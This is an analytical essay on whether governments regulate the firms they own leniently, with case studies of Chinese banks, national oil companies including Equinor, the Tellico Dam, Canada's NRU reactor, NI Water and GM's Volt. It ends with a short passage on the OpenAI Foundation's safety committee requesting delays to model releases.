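Supervisors penalised banks less often when local governments owned more of them. In the 2023 version, the reform raised the chance of a penalty by 2.7 percentage points at local banks with no local-government ownership. Each percentage point of local-government ownership reduced that increase by about 0.3 points, so a 9% stake would cancel it. In the 2025 version, the reduction is slightly smaller, at about 0.2 points. It is significant only at the 10% level for whether a branch received a penalty, but at the 5% level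 for the number of penalties.

Gong and colleagues describe this bias as small compared with the benefits of better information. They calculate that it lowered the chance of a penalty by only half a percentage point at an average bank. But the average local-government stake was just 1.5%, because most observations involved no such stake. If the relationship is linear, a 20% stake would lower the chance of a penalty by about six percentage points, more than half the average penalty rate. That figure is uncertain because few banks in the data had stakes that large, but large shareholders may still receive substantial protection.

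Leniency that grows with the size of the stake could have a financial or a political motive, as with Europe's telephone companies. Gong and colleagues also found signs of other local interests. City supervisors were tougher on local banks in provinces with many bad loans, where a bank failure would have been more dangerous for the local economy.

Banks with local-government owners might also receive fewer penalties because they break fewer rules. In *Ownership Dynamics, Risk and Regulation in Chinese Banking*, Zhang, Quinn and Sheenan (2025) offer some evidence against this. They found that among 231 Chinese banks from 2010 to 2019, state-owned ones generally carried more credit risk than others. A bank can make risky loans without breaking any rules, but the finding makes it harder to assume that state-owned banks were simply more careful. They also found that higher capital requirements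 reduced risk more at government-held banks that had no dominant shareholder, so the effect of state ownership varied.

Beijing can limit local favouritism by supervising local bank regulators. In 2018 the national regulator punished its own officials in Chengdu for failing to stop widespread fraud at a branch of Shanghai Pudong Development Bank. But the national regulator is not independent of the state either. Chorzempa and Véron (2023) conclude that state intervention, especially through the Communist Party, makes China's financial supervisors less independent and makes it hard to hold anyone accountable when they fail.

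In December 2025, China's legislature began reviewing a draft banking law that would extend oversight from banks to their major shareholders and controllers, according to Caixin Global's *China lawmakers review banking law to rein in financial risks* (2025). The law's effect on favouritism would depend on whether supervisors were as willing to use these powers against a local government as against a private investor.

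## National oil companies and their regulators

Oil-producing countries have tried a wider range of arrangements than India and China tried with their banks. Many have a national oil company, a state-owned firm that produces the country's oil and gas, and some let that company regulate the industry too. Heller and Marcel (2012), in *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots*, distinguish three models by who does the regulating:

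- **Separation of powers:** A technical agency awards licences and monitors all the oil companies. The ministry makes policy, and the national oil company only runs its business.
- **Ministry-dominated:** The ministry both makes policy and regulates.
- **Company-dominated:** The national oil company handles day-to-day regulation, and sometimes also awards licences to other companies. The law may give it this job, or it may do the job by default because it employs most of the country's oil experts.

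Development agencies usually recommend separating the regulator from the national oil company, as the OECD does for state-owned firms generally, to avoid conflicts of interest. For example, the state may collect more tax if a regulator challenges inflated costs, but a national oil company may not want its own costs challenged.

Separation requires three competent bodies, but a poor country may have only enough geologists and accountants for one. These specialists often work at the national oil company, which can pay more than the civil service.

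### How Norway divided the work

Norway is the standard example of a state that keeps oil policy, regulation and commercial operations separate. It founded its national oil company, Statoil, in 1972. A ministry directs policy, and a regulatory body with its own technical experts oversees all the oil companies, including Statoil. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance* credits this arrangement with helping to minimise conflicts of interest.

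Even in Norway, the model country, the state's oil firm received favours while separate bodies were in place. According to Thurber and Istad, in *Norway's Evolving Champion*, Statoil used its political influence to win special advantages in licensing under its first chief executive, the Labour politician Arve Johnsen. Statoil became more independent of the government after 1988, as its leaders prepared it to compete abroad, and private investors have owned part of it since 2001. But its leaders kept their personal connections to politicians, some of whom still see themselves as the company's masters.

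Thurber and Istad note that large private companies can have this kind of influence too. In Norway it is stronger because the country is small and Statoil (renamed Equinor in 2018) dominates the industry. In 2013 the state owned 67% of the company, which produced 70% of the oil and gas from Norwegian waters, according to the Revenue Watch Institute's *The 2013 Resource Governance Index*.

Thurber and Istad give more credit to Norway's civil service and politics than to its organisation chart. When Norway found oil, it was already a mature democracy with experience of regulating other natural resources. Its civil servants built their own knowledge of petroleum. Socialist and conservative parties competed for power, which helped the system develop new checks as it needed them.

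### Ten countries compared

*Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) studied ten countries with widely different ways of running their oil industries to examine whether other countries should copy Norway. It concluded that separating functions is not a prerequisite for success. The countries where separation worked had both capable institutions and strong political competition.

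Leaders without serious rivals often managed well enough with a single body for business, policy and regulation, though this arrangement might not survive a change in politics. Countries with weak institutions might also do better to combine the three functions until they had more expertise. The hardest cases were countries with weak institutions and lively political competition, where no single body could control the industry but separating the functions was difficult.

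Norway and Angola show the contrast most clearly. Thurber and Istad's chapter, *Norway's evolving champion* (2011), describes Angola's oil industry as productive and fairly efficient despite having almost no formal separation between company and regulator. Nigeria is the main hard case. *Reforming National Oil Companies* (Heller, Mahdavi and Schreuder, 2014) reports that Nigeria had a separate regulator on paper, but its national oil company used much of the regulatory power in practice.

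Political competition probably helps because a party that expects to lose power has reason to want a regulator its rivals can't control. An opposition party also gains by exposing favours to the national oil company. A leader who expects to stay in office has less reason to want either check.

These findings are little evidence of how lenient regulators are, because they measure the oil industry's performance. Heller and Marcel, who drew on the same method, count a country as successful if it produces oil efficiently, receives a fair share of the revenue, monitors operators and builds up local skills. Their criteria don't include accidents, leaks or fines. A lenient regulator could even improve a country's score by letting an unsafe platform keep producing.

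Ten chosen cases also cannot isolate the effect of separation, because a capable government is more likely both to succeed in setting up an independent regulator and to run its oil industry well without one. Heller and Marcel add that geology matters far more than any institution.

### Regulating other companies or regulating itself

The record of Angola's national oil company, Sonangol, suggests that a state-owned firm can supervise its business partners, but not that it can supervise its own operations. During a long civil war, the government concentrated the country's few oil experts in Sonangol. Heller and Marcel describe Sonangol as an effective regulator that was tough on foreign companies' costs, but for decades it left exploration and production to those companies.

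Sonangol's power caused other problems. The IMF found a gap of more than $31 billion in Angola's public accounts for 2007 to 2010, equal to about a quarter of a year's national income. According to Heller and colleagues, much of the gap came from Sonangol's spending on the government's behalf, outside the normal rules for public money.

Brazil is a closer test because its national oil company, Petrobras, had a monopoly and gained increasing power over policy and regulation while also running the oilfields. General Ernesto Geisel, who took over the company in 1968, insisted that the ministry largely leave it alone. Petrobras became a world leader in deepwater drilling, so combining the roles did not prevent technical success. Heller and Marcel's scores do not show whether it made the rigs more dangerous.

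Brazil created a separate regulator in 1997, after the return of democracy and decades of growing expertise. Algeria began a similar reform in 2005, but its other institutions were less developed, and many executives at its national oil company took the reform as a rejection of their achievements. On the World Bank's index of regulatory quality, which runs from −2.5 to 2.5, Brazil scored 0.41 around the time of its reform and Algeria −0.43.

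### Countries with few oil experts

Heller and Marcel scored countries from 1 to 5 on the technical and economic performance of their oil industries and on accountability, which includes clear roles, audits and public reporting. The table gives five of their cases.

| Country and period | Main regulator | Technical and economic score | Accountability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana, 1983–2011 | National oil company | 4 | 2 |
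| Liberia, 2000–2011 | National oil company | 2 | 3 |
| Uganda, 1985–2011 | Department in the ministry | 3 | 3 |
| Gabon, 1960–2010 | Ministry | 3 | 1 |
| Sierra Leone, 2001–2011 | Unit reporting to the president | 1 | 1 |

Heller and Marcel conclude that countries with few experts have done better technically when they concentrated resources in the national oil company. The difference is based on a few cases, and a lucky discovery can change a country's score. Ghana's score of 4, for example, is largely due to the Jubilee field, which a group of foreign companies found in 2007.

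Ghana's later history supports separating the roles of oil company and regulator when the conflict of interest between them is about to become serious. Its national oil company did not operate any fields, so for years its role as regulator attracted little attention. Calls for an independent regulator grew when the Jubilee field started producing in 2010 and the company announced plans to expand its own business. A 2011 law created a petroleum commission to issue permits and oversee safety, and gave the company six months to stop advising on regulation.

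Mozambique shows that a poor country can also start with separation if it has help. It set up a regulatory agency as its civil war ended in 1992 and scored a 4 for technical and economic performance. But it received more Norwegian petroleum aid than any other country, and its national oil company could not afford its share of the projects it had joined.

The later study by Heller and colleagues provides data to check the pattern across 12 companies. They rated how well each company had achieved its government's technical and economic goals, and recorded whether it had a regulatory role. Petronas appears twice in their list of roles, but the first entry is evidently meant to be Petrobras.

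| Government goals achieved | Companies with a regulatory role | Companies without one |
|---|---|---|
| High | Petronas (Malaysia), Sonangol (Angola) | Petrobras (Brazil), Saudi Aramco, Statoil (Norway) |
| Moderate | GNPC (Ghana) | KazMunaiGas (Kazakhstan), PetroVietnam |
| Low | NIOC (Iran), NNPC (Nigeria) | Pemex (Mexico), SNH (Cameroon) |

Two of the five companies that regulated received a high rating, as did three of the seven that did not, so the proportions are almost equal. This agrees with Thurber and colleagues but does not independently confirm their findings, because Heller worked on all three studies and the 2014 ratings partly follow the earlier ones.

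### Norway's safety regulator and Equinor

Better evidence on safety comes from Norway. The Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), now called Havtil, supervises safety on oil platforms and at onshore plants. In the late 2010s it answered to the labour ministry, while the oil ministry managed the state's stake in Equinor. The regulator and the state's stake were therefore under different ministers in the same government.

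Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019), which reports to parliament, investigated the work of the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), mainly its work from 2013 to 2017. The office studied four facilities and concluded that the PSA's supervision had done little to improve how the companies handled safety. It called this "serious", the second-harshest of its four grades of criticism.

One of the cases was a 2016 incident on the Songa Endurance, a drilling rig working for Equinor. It was one of five serious incidents since 2004 with many of the same underlying causes. After incidents in 2010, 2012 and 2016, the PSA ordered Equinor to work out why its earlier fixes had failed, but did not check thoroughly enough that the company had done so. Equinor's own investigation of the 2016 incident found that financial concerns had taken priority over safety.

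The PSA had also missed problems at Mongstad, Equinor's refinery on the west coast. It knew the plant had recurring gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog. Yet in 2016 it audited the plant's management system without inspecting the condition of the equipment. Cuts in maintenance spending contributed to a serious gas leak later that year. Equinor had known more about the problems than it told the PSA.

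When the PSA found breaches, it rarely did more than order the company to fix them. It had never penalized a company for a violation or imposed a coercive fine to make one obey an order. It suspended operations only once in the period.

### Whether the PSA favoured the state's company

The PSA was lenient, but the audit does not show that it was more lenient with Equinor than with other companies. The PSA treated the Italian company Eni similarly. It repeatedly found serious breaches at Eni's Goliat platform from 2012 onwards, but still let the platform start up in January 2016 without proper control of equipment that could ignite gas. It halted production only in autumn 2017, after someone reported concerns about the electrical system.

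This was the only suspension in the period, so the PSA used its strictest measure against a company other than Equinor. Goliat is an imperfect comparison, however, because Equinor was Eni's partner in the field and the Norwegian state also had money at stake there.

The Office of the Auditor General noted that Equinor was central to three of the four cases, which is about the share to be expected for a company responsible for over 70% of Norway's petroleum activity. Equinor's size also makes favouritism harder to detect. If years of dealing mostly with the state's company had made the PSA too trusting of every company, a comparison between companies would show no difference.

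The labour minister replied that the four projects were unusually demanding and did not represent the PSA's work as a whole. She defended a system based on dialogue and trust because it makes companies clearly responsible for safety. The auditors answered that the PSA had watched these facilities more closely than most. That makes its failure to get problems fixed more worrying. But the minister had a point about the overall record, as there had been no major accident in the PSA's area since 1985.

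The head of the PSA, Anne Myhrvold, accepted that the criticism about enforcement could be right in certain cases, according to Havtil's *Report from the Auditor General call for stricter supervision*. Her ministry had not been well placed to notice problems with enforcement, because it judged the PSA's effect on the companies largely by what the companies told the PSA at annual meetings.

The owner was not watching closely either. NewsInEnglish.no's *Oil ministry scolded over Equinor* reports that the Auditor General, in a separate investigation, found the oil ministry had not demanded enough information about Equinor's troubled business abroad. Shapiro and Willig's model assumes that a government learns more about a firm by owning it, but the ministry has to ask for the information.

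### The Mongstad prosecution

In December 2020 the Norwegian Environment Agency and Bellona, an environmental foundation, reported pollution at Equinor's Mongstad refinery to Økokrim, which prosecutes economic and environmental crime in Norway. Five years later Økokrim demanded 720 million kroner (roughly $70 million) from the Equinor subsidiary that runs the refinery, with 220 million as a fine and 500 million as confiscation.

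In *NOK 720 million fine and confiscation for Equinor*, Økokrim alleges that the company neglected maintenance for decades, causing illegal gas emissions and oil spills between 2016 and 2021. The worst incident released 40 tons of gas containing hydrogen sulphide, which could have killed several workers. Økokrim said the fine was the second highest ever imposed on a Norwegian company.

Equinor (2025) denied that it had failed in its duty to maintain the plant and said it had discovered and reported the discharges itself. It refused the penalty, so the case went to court. A seven-week trial began on 1 September 2026, according to *Økokrim har gitt Equinor bot på 720 millionar kroner* (Hovland, 2026).

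The prosecution is good evidence that a Norwegian authority will seek a large penalty from a majority state-owned company. It is less certain that such a penalty would deter neglect. Økokrim based the amounts on what the company had saved by skimping on maintenance. Suppose the 500 million equals those savings. A company that cared only about money, and faced no other cost from neglect, would then do the maintenance only if it thought it had a more than 69% chance of paying the full 720 million.

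State ownership weakens the financial effect further, because fines go to the treasury. With a 67% stake, the state would bear about 482 million of the penalty as a shareholder and collect all 720 million as a government, for a net gain of 238 million at the expense of private investors. If it owned the whole company, the penalty would cost it nothing overall. Managers might still fear bad publicity or losing their jobs, but a fine gives the state as owner little reason to insist on better maintenance. An order to halt production would cost the state money, because the treasury does not recover the value of the lost output.

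### Stricter orders at Mongstad

The safety regulator, Havtil, has also acted more firmly at Mongstad in recent years. It issued an order to Equinor in July 2023 after a serious incident that January. Its follow-up audit, *Equinor Mongstad follow up of investigation and order*, found that Equinor had still not complied satisfactorily.

On 29 October 2025, two people at Mongstad were exposed to chemicals that included benzene, which causes cancer. Havtil first heard about it three weeks later, on 19 November. While investigating, it learned how the plant handled methanol in the same kind of work, and on 28 November it ordered Equinor to stop the methanol work. The order cites an "immediate and real risk to life and health" and bars Equinor from resuming until Havtil has seen proof of a risk assessment and written instructions (Havtil, 2025). On 11 December, Havtil reported the company to the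 police over the October exposure (Havtil, 2025).

This was quicker and tougher than the PSA's approach at Goliat, and it came after the Auditor General had called for stricter enforcement. But the order covered only one task, the handling of methanol when workers fill certain measuring instruments. Stopping it probably cost Equinor little, which means a small L in the worked example, so the order doesn't show that the regulator would shut a refinery.

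### Norway and Mexico

Mexico's experience shows that keeping regulation out of the national oil company does not guarantee good results. Heller and colleagues list the company, Pemex, as having no regulatory role, but give it a low rating because it had failed to stop a decline in production or generate enough investment. The separation may not have been complete, since they mention in a note to the list that a recent reform took regulatory powers away from Pemex.

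Mexican policymakers had looked to Norway as a possible blueprint, and in 2013 Mexico changed its constitution to reform the industry. In 2025 it moved in the opposite direction, abolishing its separate hydrocarbons and energy regulators and transferring their work to the energy ministry and a new commission attached to it. This is more like Heller and Marcel's ministry-dominated model, in which regulators have political backing but politicians are also closer to everyday decisions.

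Mexico's government also depended on its oil company in a way that Norway's did not. Of the 12 companies that Heller and colleagues studied, only Statoil did no work that would normally fall to other parts of the state, such as paying for fuel subsidies, public works or the national debt. Pemex did some of this work. A government that relies on its oil company to pay such bills has more to lose when a regulator stops production, so Mexico's had an extra motive for leniency. This does not show that enforcement was lenient, and neither does Pemex's low rating, which reflects its output and investment, not how inspectors treated it.

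In Norway, many people outside the oil ministry could put pressure on Equinor. Parliament's scrutiny committee questioned oil executives and the labour minister in public about the Auditor General's findings, as Stortinget's *Åpen høring i kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen* (2019) records. The Mongstad prosecution started with a complaint from an environmental agency and a private foundation, not from the safety regulator.

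Bellona used the same route again in September 2026, when it and a group of workers filed a criminal complaint about Equinor's gas plant at Melkøya, alleging serious safety breaches and more than 50 injuries. According to *Equinor anmeldes av egne ansatte og Bellona* (Tveitdal, 2026), the foundation had reviewed nearly 200 documents and interviewed dozens of workers. The allegations may prove wrong, but the police can now examine them without waiting for the owner or the safety regulator to act.

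## Safety disputes at publicly owned firms

Public disputes between regulators and state-owned firms can produce court rulings, statutes and transcripts in which officials give their reasons. Penalty statistics rarely include such reasons. These disputes can therefore show how a government's interest in its own firm influences the firm's regulators, although each dispute usually has more than one explanation.

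### The Tellico Dam

The US federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company that also builds dams. In the 1970s TVA was building a dam at Tellico, on the Little Tennessee River, but two federal environmental laws impeded the project. The National Environmental Policy Act required federal bodies to study the effects of such projects. The Endangered Species Act, which the Interior Department administers, protected the snail darter, a small fish that lived in the stretch of river the dam would flood.

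TVA resisted both laws and lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases, according to Konisky and Teodoro, who summarise earlier histories. The best-known defeat came in 1978, in a suit brought by opponents of the dam. The Supreme Court held that TVA could not complete the dam, even though it was nearly finished. In 1979, a committee of senior officials with the power to grant exemptions refused to grant one, but later that year Congress ordered TVA to finish the dam in a clause of a spending bill.

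Wilson and Rachal had predicted in their 1977 essay that a public body that lost to a regulator would turn to its allies elsewhere in government. Congress changed the law for a single project, so TVA got its dam without any leniency from inspectors or judges.

The role of public ownership is less clear. Congress can exempt private projects too, and its members may want a dam in their region whoever builds it. The political motive is also easier to see than a financial one, since a dam brings construction work even if it never earns the treasury money.

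In a 1985 case study, Robert Durant found that TVA also resisted the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act. Konisky and Teodoro read the study as support for Wilson and Rachal. But Durant was optimistic overall about government's ability to regulate itself, and he warned against generalising from one case. His warning applies to this whole small literature, because TVA is its most frequent subject and several studies that seem to confirm each other are partly based on the same company.

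### The NRU reactor

The Canadian government owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which ran the National Research Universal (NRU) reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission licensed the reactor. Gary Lunn, the natural resources minister, was responsible for both the company and the commission.

NRU produced more than half the world's medical isotopes, according to Physics World (2008). Doctors use these radioactive materials to scan patients and treat cancer. The most widely used ones decay within days, so hospitals cannot stockpile them.

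AECL shut the reactor down for scheduled maintenance in November 2007. According to the opinion site rabble.ca, the commission's staff found that month that AECL had been violating its licence. Two cooling pumps were not connected to a backup power supply designed to survive an earthquake. Before the reactor could restart, the commission wanted a complete safety case, a documented argument that the reactor could run safely.

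AECL told the House of Commons that it had already submitted its case and that the commission had merely asked more questions. Linda Keen, the commission's president, did not accept that the case was complete. Lunn later said he had urged her to put the matter to the commission for a decision, and had turned to Parliament when it became obvious that this would not happen.

On 11 December 2007, members of the Commons questioned Keen and AECL. One member asked whether the commission had studied the risk to patients of leaving the reactor off. Keen replied that the commission understood the need for isotopes, since it also regulated hospitals, but that its mandate from Parliament was "very clear" (openparliament.ca, 2007). Parliament then passed Bill C-38, which let AECL run the reactor for 120 days despite any conditions in its licence.

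The government removed Keen as president on 15 January 2008. She remained a full-time member of the commission, and Michael Binder, a career civil servant, became president, according to World Nuclear News' *Fallout from isotope crisis hits top regulator*. Keen had agreed to testify to a Commons committee around that time but cancelled at the last minute, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources' *Evidence* (2008).

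### Isotopes or ownership

The isotope shortage could explain the bill without any favouritism toward a state company. Lunn said he had no doubt people would have died if the government had not acted. Ministers were also looking for isotopes from other countries and for alternative scans, which suggests they were worried about patients and not just about AECL.

Opposition members voted for the bill too. One of them, Claude DeBellefeuille of the Bloc Québécois, later told Lunn that her party had chosen the lesser of two evils and had never doubted Keen's competence, according to openparliament.ca. A government would probably have faced the same pressure if a private company had owned the reactor.

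In the earlier worked example, an overseer can be too strict if a shutdown hurts customers as well as the firm. NRU may have been such a case, depending on the chance of an accident during those 120 days and on how many patients would have gone without treatment. The debate produced no agreed estimate of either. Even the figures given for the reactor's share of world supply varied, from "over 50%" in one exchange to 70% in another.

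Ownership may have mattered more before the crisis, when the government could have used its power as an owner to make AECL connect the pumps. Parliament would then not have had to choose between connecting the pumps and treating patients.

The shortage is also a weaker explanation for Keen's removal, because the reactor was running again by then. In reasons published by the House of Commons of Canada, the government criticised her "lack of leadership" during the shutdown and said its greatest concern was her failure to consider the shortage fully and in time. That complaint was fair if the law allowed the commission to weigh the needs of patients. But Keen's answer in the Commons implied that the law limited the commission to nuclear safety, in which case the government removed her for keeping to her mandate.

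Either way, her removal probably did more lasting damage to the commission's independence than the bill did. The bill covered one reactor and expired after four months, and members of Parliament had to vote for it in public. But every later president would know that they could lose the job over a long shutdown at a state company.

### Water authorities that policed themselves

From 1974, England and Wales went further than Canada by having ten regional water authorities both run the sewage works and police river pollution. If an authority's own works released too much sewage, the authority was responsible for taking action against itself.

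The Water Act 1989 ended this arrangement. It led to the sale of the water and sewage businesses to private investors and moved the policing of rivers to a new public body, the National Rivers Authority. Because ownership and regulation changed together, a rise or fall in prosecutions after 1989 could not show which change was responsible.

Northern Ireland offers a better test, because it separated the utility from its regulator but kept the utility public. Until 2007, a government agency with Crown immunity from prosecution ran the water and sewage system. NI Water, a government-owned company without that immunity, then took over. The Department for Infrastructure is its only shareholder, and the infrastructure minister appoints its board. The Northern Ireland Environment Agency (NIEA), which belongs to a different department, polices the company's pollution.

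### A special agreement on enforcement

NI Water inherited sewage works that could not meet British or European standards, and nobody expected it to fix them quickly, so in 2007 the environmental regulator and other parts of government agreed on a Statement of Regulatory Principles and Intent (SORPI). According to the Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Water Quality in Northern Ireland’s Rivers and Lakes*, enforcement was to emphasise management failures. Where pollution resulted from past underinvestment, the regulator would act through a "proportionate enforcement regime" linked to the company's building programme.

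The approach made some sense at first, because fining a new company for its old pipes would not have replaced them. NIEA's staff told the auditors that they still thought it had been right for 2007. NI Water (2026) adds that SORPI was a temporary measure that also let builders keep connecting new homes to the sewers.

The owner controls much of the building programme's budget. Households in Northern Ireland pay no separate water charge, so the Department for Infrastructure pays the company a subsidy instead, which came to £318.6 million in 2021–22. The company needed £2.1 billion of capital investment between 2021 and 2027, and the department told the auditors that limits on public spending would affect how much of it went ahead. Under SORPI, the less the government spends on sewage works, the more of the resulting pollution the company can attribute to underinvestment. The owner can therefore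 weaken enforcement by keeping the budget tight, without a minister contacting the regulator.

The owner's financial motive here is to avoid spending rather than to collect dividends. An owner can have as much reason to regulate a subsidised company leniently as a profitable one.

### Sampling by appointment

NIEA has also been lenient in how it looks for breaches. Each year it agrees a schedule for sampling the treated water that leaves NI Water's larger sewage works. NI Water has a contractor collect the samples, analyses most of them in its own laboratory and sends NIEA the results. The company therefore knows in advance when each sample is due. The Audit Office traced this partly to the old Crown immunity and found it inconsistent with practice in the rest of the UK.

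NIEA began a reform in 2016 to introduce unannounced sampling, which it said would improve both the running of the works and the quality of the water. The change will take effect in 2027 at the earliest, and that date depends on NI Water's funding. A manager who knows the date of a test can make sure the plant is running well that day, so the company's compliance record may overstate its usual performance. There is no reason to assume that NI Water falsifies results, since it has accredited laboratories and outside auditors.

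Public ownership alone does not explain the advance notice. The rest of the UK includes Scotland, where the water company is also state-owned.

The number of pollution incidents linked to NI Water fell by 43% after 2014. Inspectors rated 68 of the 572 incidents confirmed between January 2017 and September 2021 as high or medium in severity. But sewage works and overflows still release more than 20 million tonnes of untreated sewage and wastewater a year, according to DAERA (2026), the environment and agriculture department that includes NIEA.

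NIEA was not strict with private polluters either. It inspected only 1% of farms under its main checks, and over five years polluting cost farmers less than £500,000 in fines and lost subsidies. NIEA may be a weak regulator in general, as Norway's oil safety regulator may have been in the years auditors studied. But farmers had no written agreement like SORPI.

### Attempts to end the agreement

In April 2025, NIEA began consulting NI Water about leaving SORPI. That October, DAERA's *Independent Review of Environmental Governance in Northern Ireland* (2025) recommended leaving. The review's expert panel called it "inconsistent and unfair" to treat NI Water differently from other regulated parties. It also wanted to move NIEA's work to a public body outside the department, and noted that reviews had been recommending more independence since 1990.

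The Utility Regulator, which controls NI Water's prices, had a separate statement of the same name and annulled it on 1 October 2025. In November the Office for Environmental Protection, a watchdog for public bodies, opened an investigation into the owner's department, the environment department and the Utility Regulator over sewage in Belfast Lough (OEP, 2025).

Andrew Muir, the environment minister, proposed in March 2026 that NIEA withdraw from SORPI. His department acknowledged that SORPI "constrains regulatory enforcement action". Muir said he wanted NI Water regulated on the same basis as every other industry, and promised a bill to raise the maximum fine for water pollution to £50,000.

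NI Water agreed that SORPI should end, but only in stages and with guaranteed funding. It also disputes that SORPI gives it immunity. In its *Statement on Independent Review of Environmental Governance in NI*, it says that it has faced court several times since 2007 and that fines leave less money for improvements. This is a reasonable objection to fines, and it resembles the problem at Mongstad, where the Norwegian state would collect a penalty that it partly paid. A £50,000 fine would also equal less than an hour and a half of NI Water's subsidy. But the objection does not apply to orders, surprise inspections or penalties for individual managers.

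Muir had to seek the agreement of the other ministers in Northern Ireland's government on how to enforce the law against NI Water, as Irish Farmers Journal's *Muir keen to end bye ball for NI Water* reported. One of them was Liz Kimmins, the infrastructure minister, who acts for NI Water's owner. The regulator and the company come under separate departments, but the company's owner is represented in the cabinet to which the enforcement decision goes.

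By October 2026 Muir was still trying to end the arrangement. *The sad saga of Lough Neagh exposed* (2026), on the political blog Slugger O'Toole, quotes a newspaper interview in which he said Kimmins had agreed to meet him about Lough Neagh, the lake that supplies most of Northern Ireland's drinking water and receives some of its sewage. Weeks later they had not met, although they work in the same building.

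### Looking for a stricter owner

Kimmins has been firmer with NI Water on other matters. In September 2026 she ordered a forensic audit of the company's governance, citing the severity of the concerns and the time the company had taken to investigate them (Kimmins, 2026, *Announcement of a Forensic Audit into the Governance Systems in NI Water*). An outside environmental inspector would have found it hard to order such an audit. But the audit was not about sewage and came after problems had built up, so it is only weak evidence of what a strict owner might do for safety.

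The Republic of Ireland has a stricter record on sewage. Its environmental regulator had prosecuted Uisce Éireann, the state-owned water company, on 35 occasions over wastewater, according to The Irish Times' *Uisce Éireann prosecuted by environment watchdog on ‘35 occasions’ over wastewater discharge* (2026). A regulator can evidently take a state company to court repeatedly. But the prosecutions do not show that the Irish state was a demanding owner, and fewer might have been necessary if it had been. An Irish parliamentary committee heard that the problems were continuing because of both investment and operations, although the company said its compliance had improved.

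Neither example shows a public owner imposing stricter safety than private owners did, though Hart and colleagues' model allows for this. Showing it would require a comparison with similar private firms, and evidence that the owner ordered stricter safety before a regulator or a scandal forced it to act.

### General Motors and the Volt

The US government became a shareholder in General Motors (GM) when it rescued the carmaker in 2009. In January 2012 it still held about 26% of the company, roughly the same share as the OpenAI Foundation holds in OpenAI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulated the safety of GM's cars. The dispute concerned the Chevrolet Volt, a new large-battery car that the Obama administration had promoted.

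NHTSA crashed a Volt in a routine side-impact test in May 2011. The parked wreck caught fire about three weeks later, and three nearby vehicles also burned. The table lists the main dates from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform hearing *Volt Vehicle Fire* (2012).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 June 2011 | NHTSA learns of the fire |
| October 2011 | Its head, David Strickland, testifies to Congress about fuel economy and does not mention the fire |
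| November 2011 | Bloomberg reports the fire |
| 24 November 2011 | A battery that NHTSA had deliberately damaged a week earlier catches fire |
| 25 November 2011 | NHTSA opens a formal investigation |
| 6 December 2011 | The Secretary of Transportation says the Volt is safe |
| 20 January 2012 | NHTSA closes the investigation without ordering a recall |

Jim Jordan, the Republican who chaired the hearing, accused NHTSA of withholding information from the public for six months. He argued that the administration had a conflict of interest because it owned part of GM and the President was "politically reliant" on the company's success. Frommer (2012) reported in *House Panel Challenges Government Response on Volt* that Jordan's committee staff made a similar charge and also accused regulators of being unprepared for battery fires. Jordan conceded, however, that it remained to be seen whether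 GM had received special treatment.

Strickland replied that NHTSA had spent those months working out what had happened. At first it could not rule out arson or a fault in one of the other vehicles. It crashed more Volts and could not reproduce the fire, so its engineers built new equipment to damage the battery directly. He said NHTSA rarely opens a formal investigation without an incident on the road, and there had been none. He also said neither GM nor anyone above him had asked him to keep quiet, and that he would have warned the public at once if there had been an imminent danger.

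The technical part of this answer is fairly convincing. Only about 6,000 to 8,000 Volts were on the road, and House Oversight Democrats (2012) noted that no owner had experienced a similar fire. GM also offered to reinforce the area around the battery, and NHTSA's tests of the change produced no leaks or fires.

His explanation for the silence is weaker. NHTSA could have told drivers, tow-truck operators and firefighters that a damaged battery might ignite weeks after a crash, without first deciding whether the car was defective. The Secretary's statement also looks bad because he declared the car safe 11 days into an investigation that had more than six weeks left, although Strickland maintained that it had been safe to drive all along.

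Even if NHTSA did go easy on the Volt, the government's shares may not have been the reason. The motives Jordan listed included the President's support for electric cars and negotiations with carmakers over fuel-economy rules, both of which would have existed without the shares. Mike Kelly, a Republican congressman whose family had a GM dealership, blamed the regulator's enthusiasm for green technology and praised GM. Inexperience is another possible reason, since NHTSA's engineers had not drained the battery after the crash. To isolate the effect of ownership, a researcher would need to know how long NHTSA took to deal with similar test fires in cars from companies the government did not own.

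Leniency in the Volt case is therefore alleged but not established. Unlike in the Canadian case, there is no record of the government protecting its firm through an order, statute or dismissal. But because the government held shares in GM, NHTSA could not clear the company's car without raising suspicion about the agency's motives, even if its engineers were right.

### Disputes that never surface

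All of these disputes became public because someone refused to give way or information got out. Keen would not let the reactor restart, opponents of the Tellico Dam went to court, and a reporter found out about the Volt. If Keen had accepted AECL's safety case, there would have been no bill, dismissal or transcript. The regulators who give way most readily are therefore the least likely to become case studies.

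The same problem makes strict owners hard to detect. If a minister tells a state company to replace a faulty pump before an inspector notices it, there is no dispute to study. Collecting more cases like these would not show how often owners protect their firms, because successful pressure and successful prevention both tend to go unrecorded.

The cases are more useful for showing how an owner's interest can affect safety regulation. Congress exempted a single dam, Canada's government dismissed a regulator, and Northern Ireland tied enforcement to a budget that the owner controls. None of these required a bribe or a dishonest inspector. Separating the regulator from the company would not have prevented them, because the two were already separate and the decisions came from higher in government.

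Routine audits can find leniency that nobody has complained about. Northern Ireland's auditors learned about the pre-announced sampling by examining NIEA's ordinary work, much as Norway's auditors did with oil safety. Using the same method on a random selection of public and private firms could give a rough idea of how common leniency is.

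## The OpenAI Foundation's record as owner and overseer

Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, gave a rare public account of how the committee has used its powers when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the organisation of abandoning its charitable mission. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said that on many other occasions a model was late because the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

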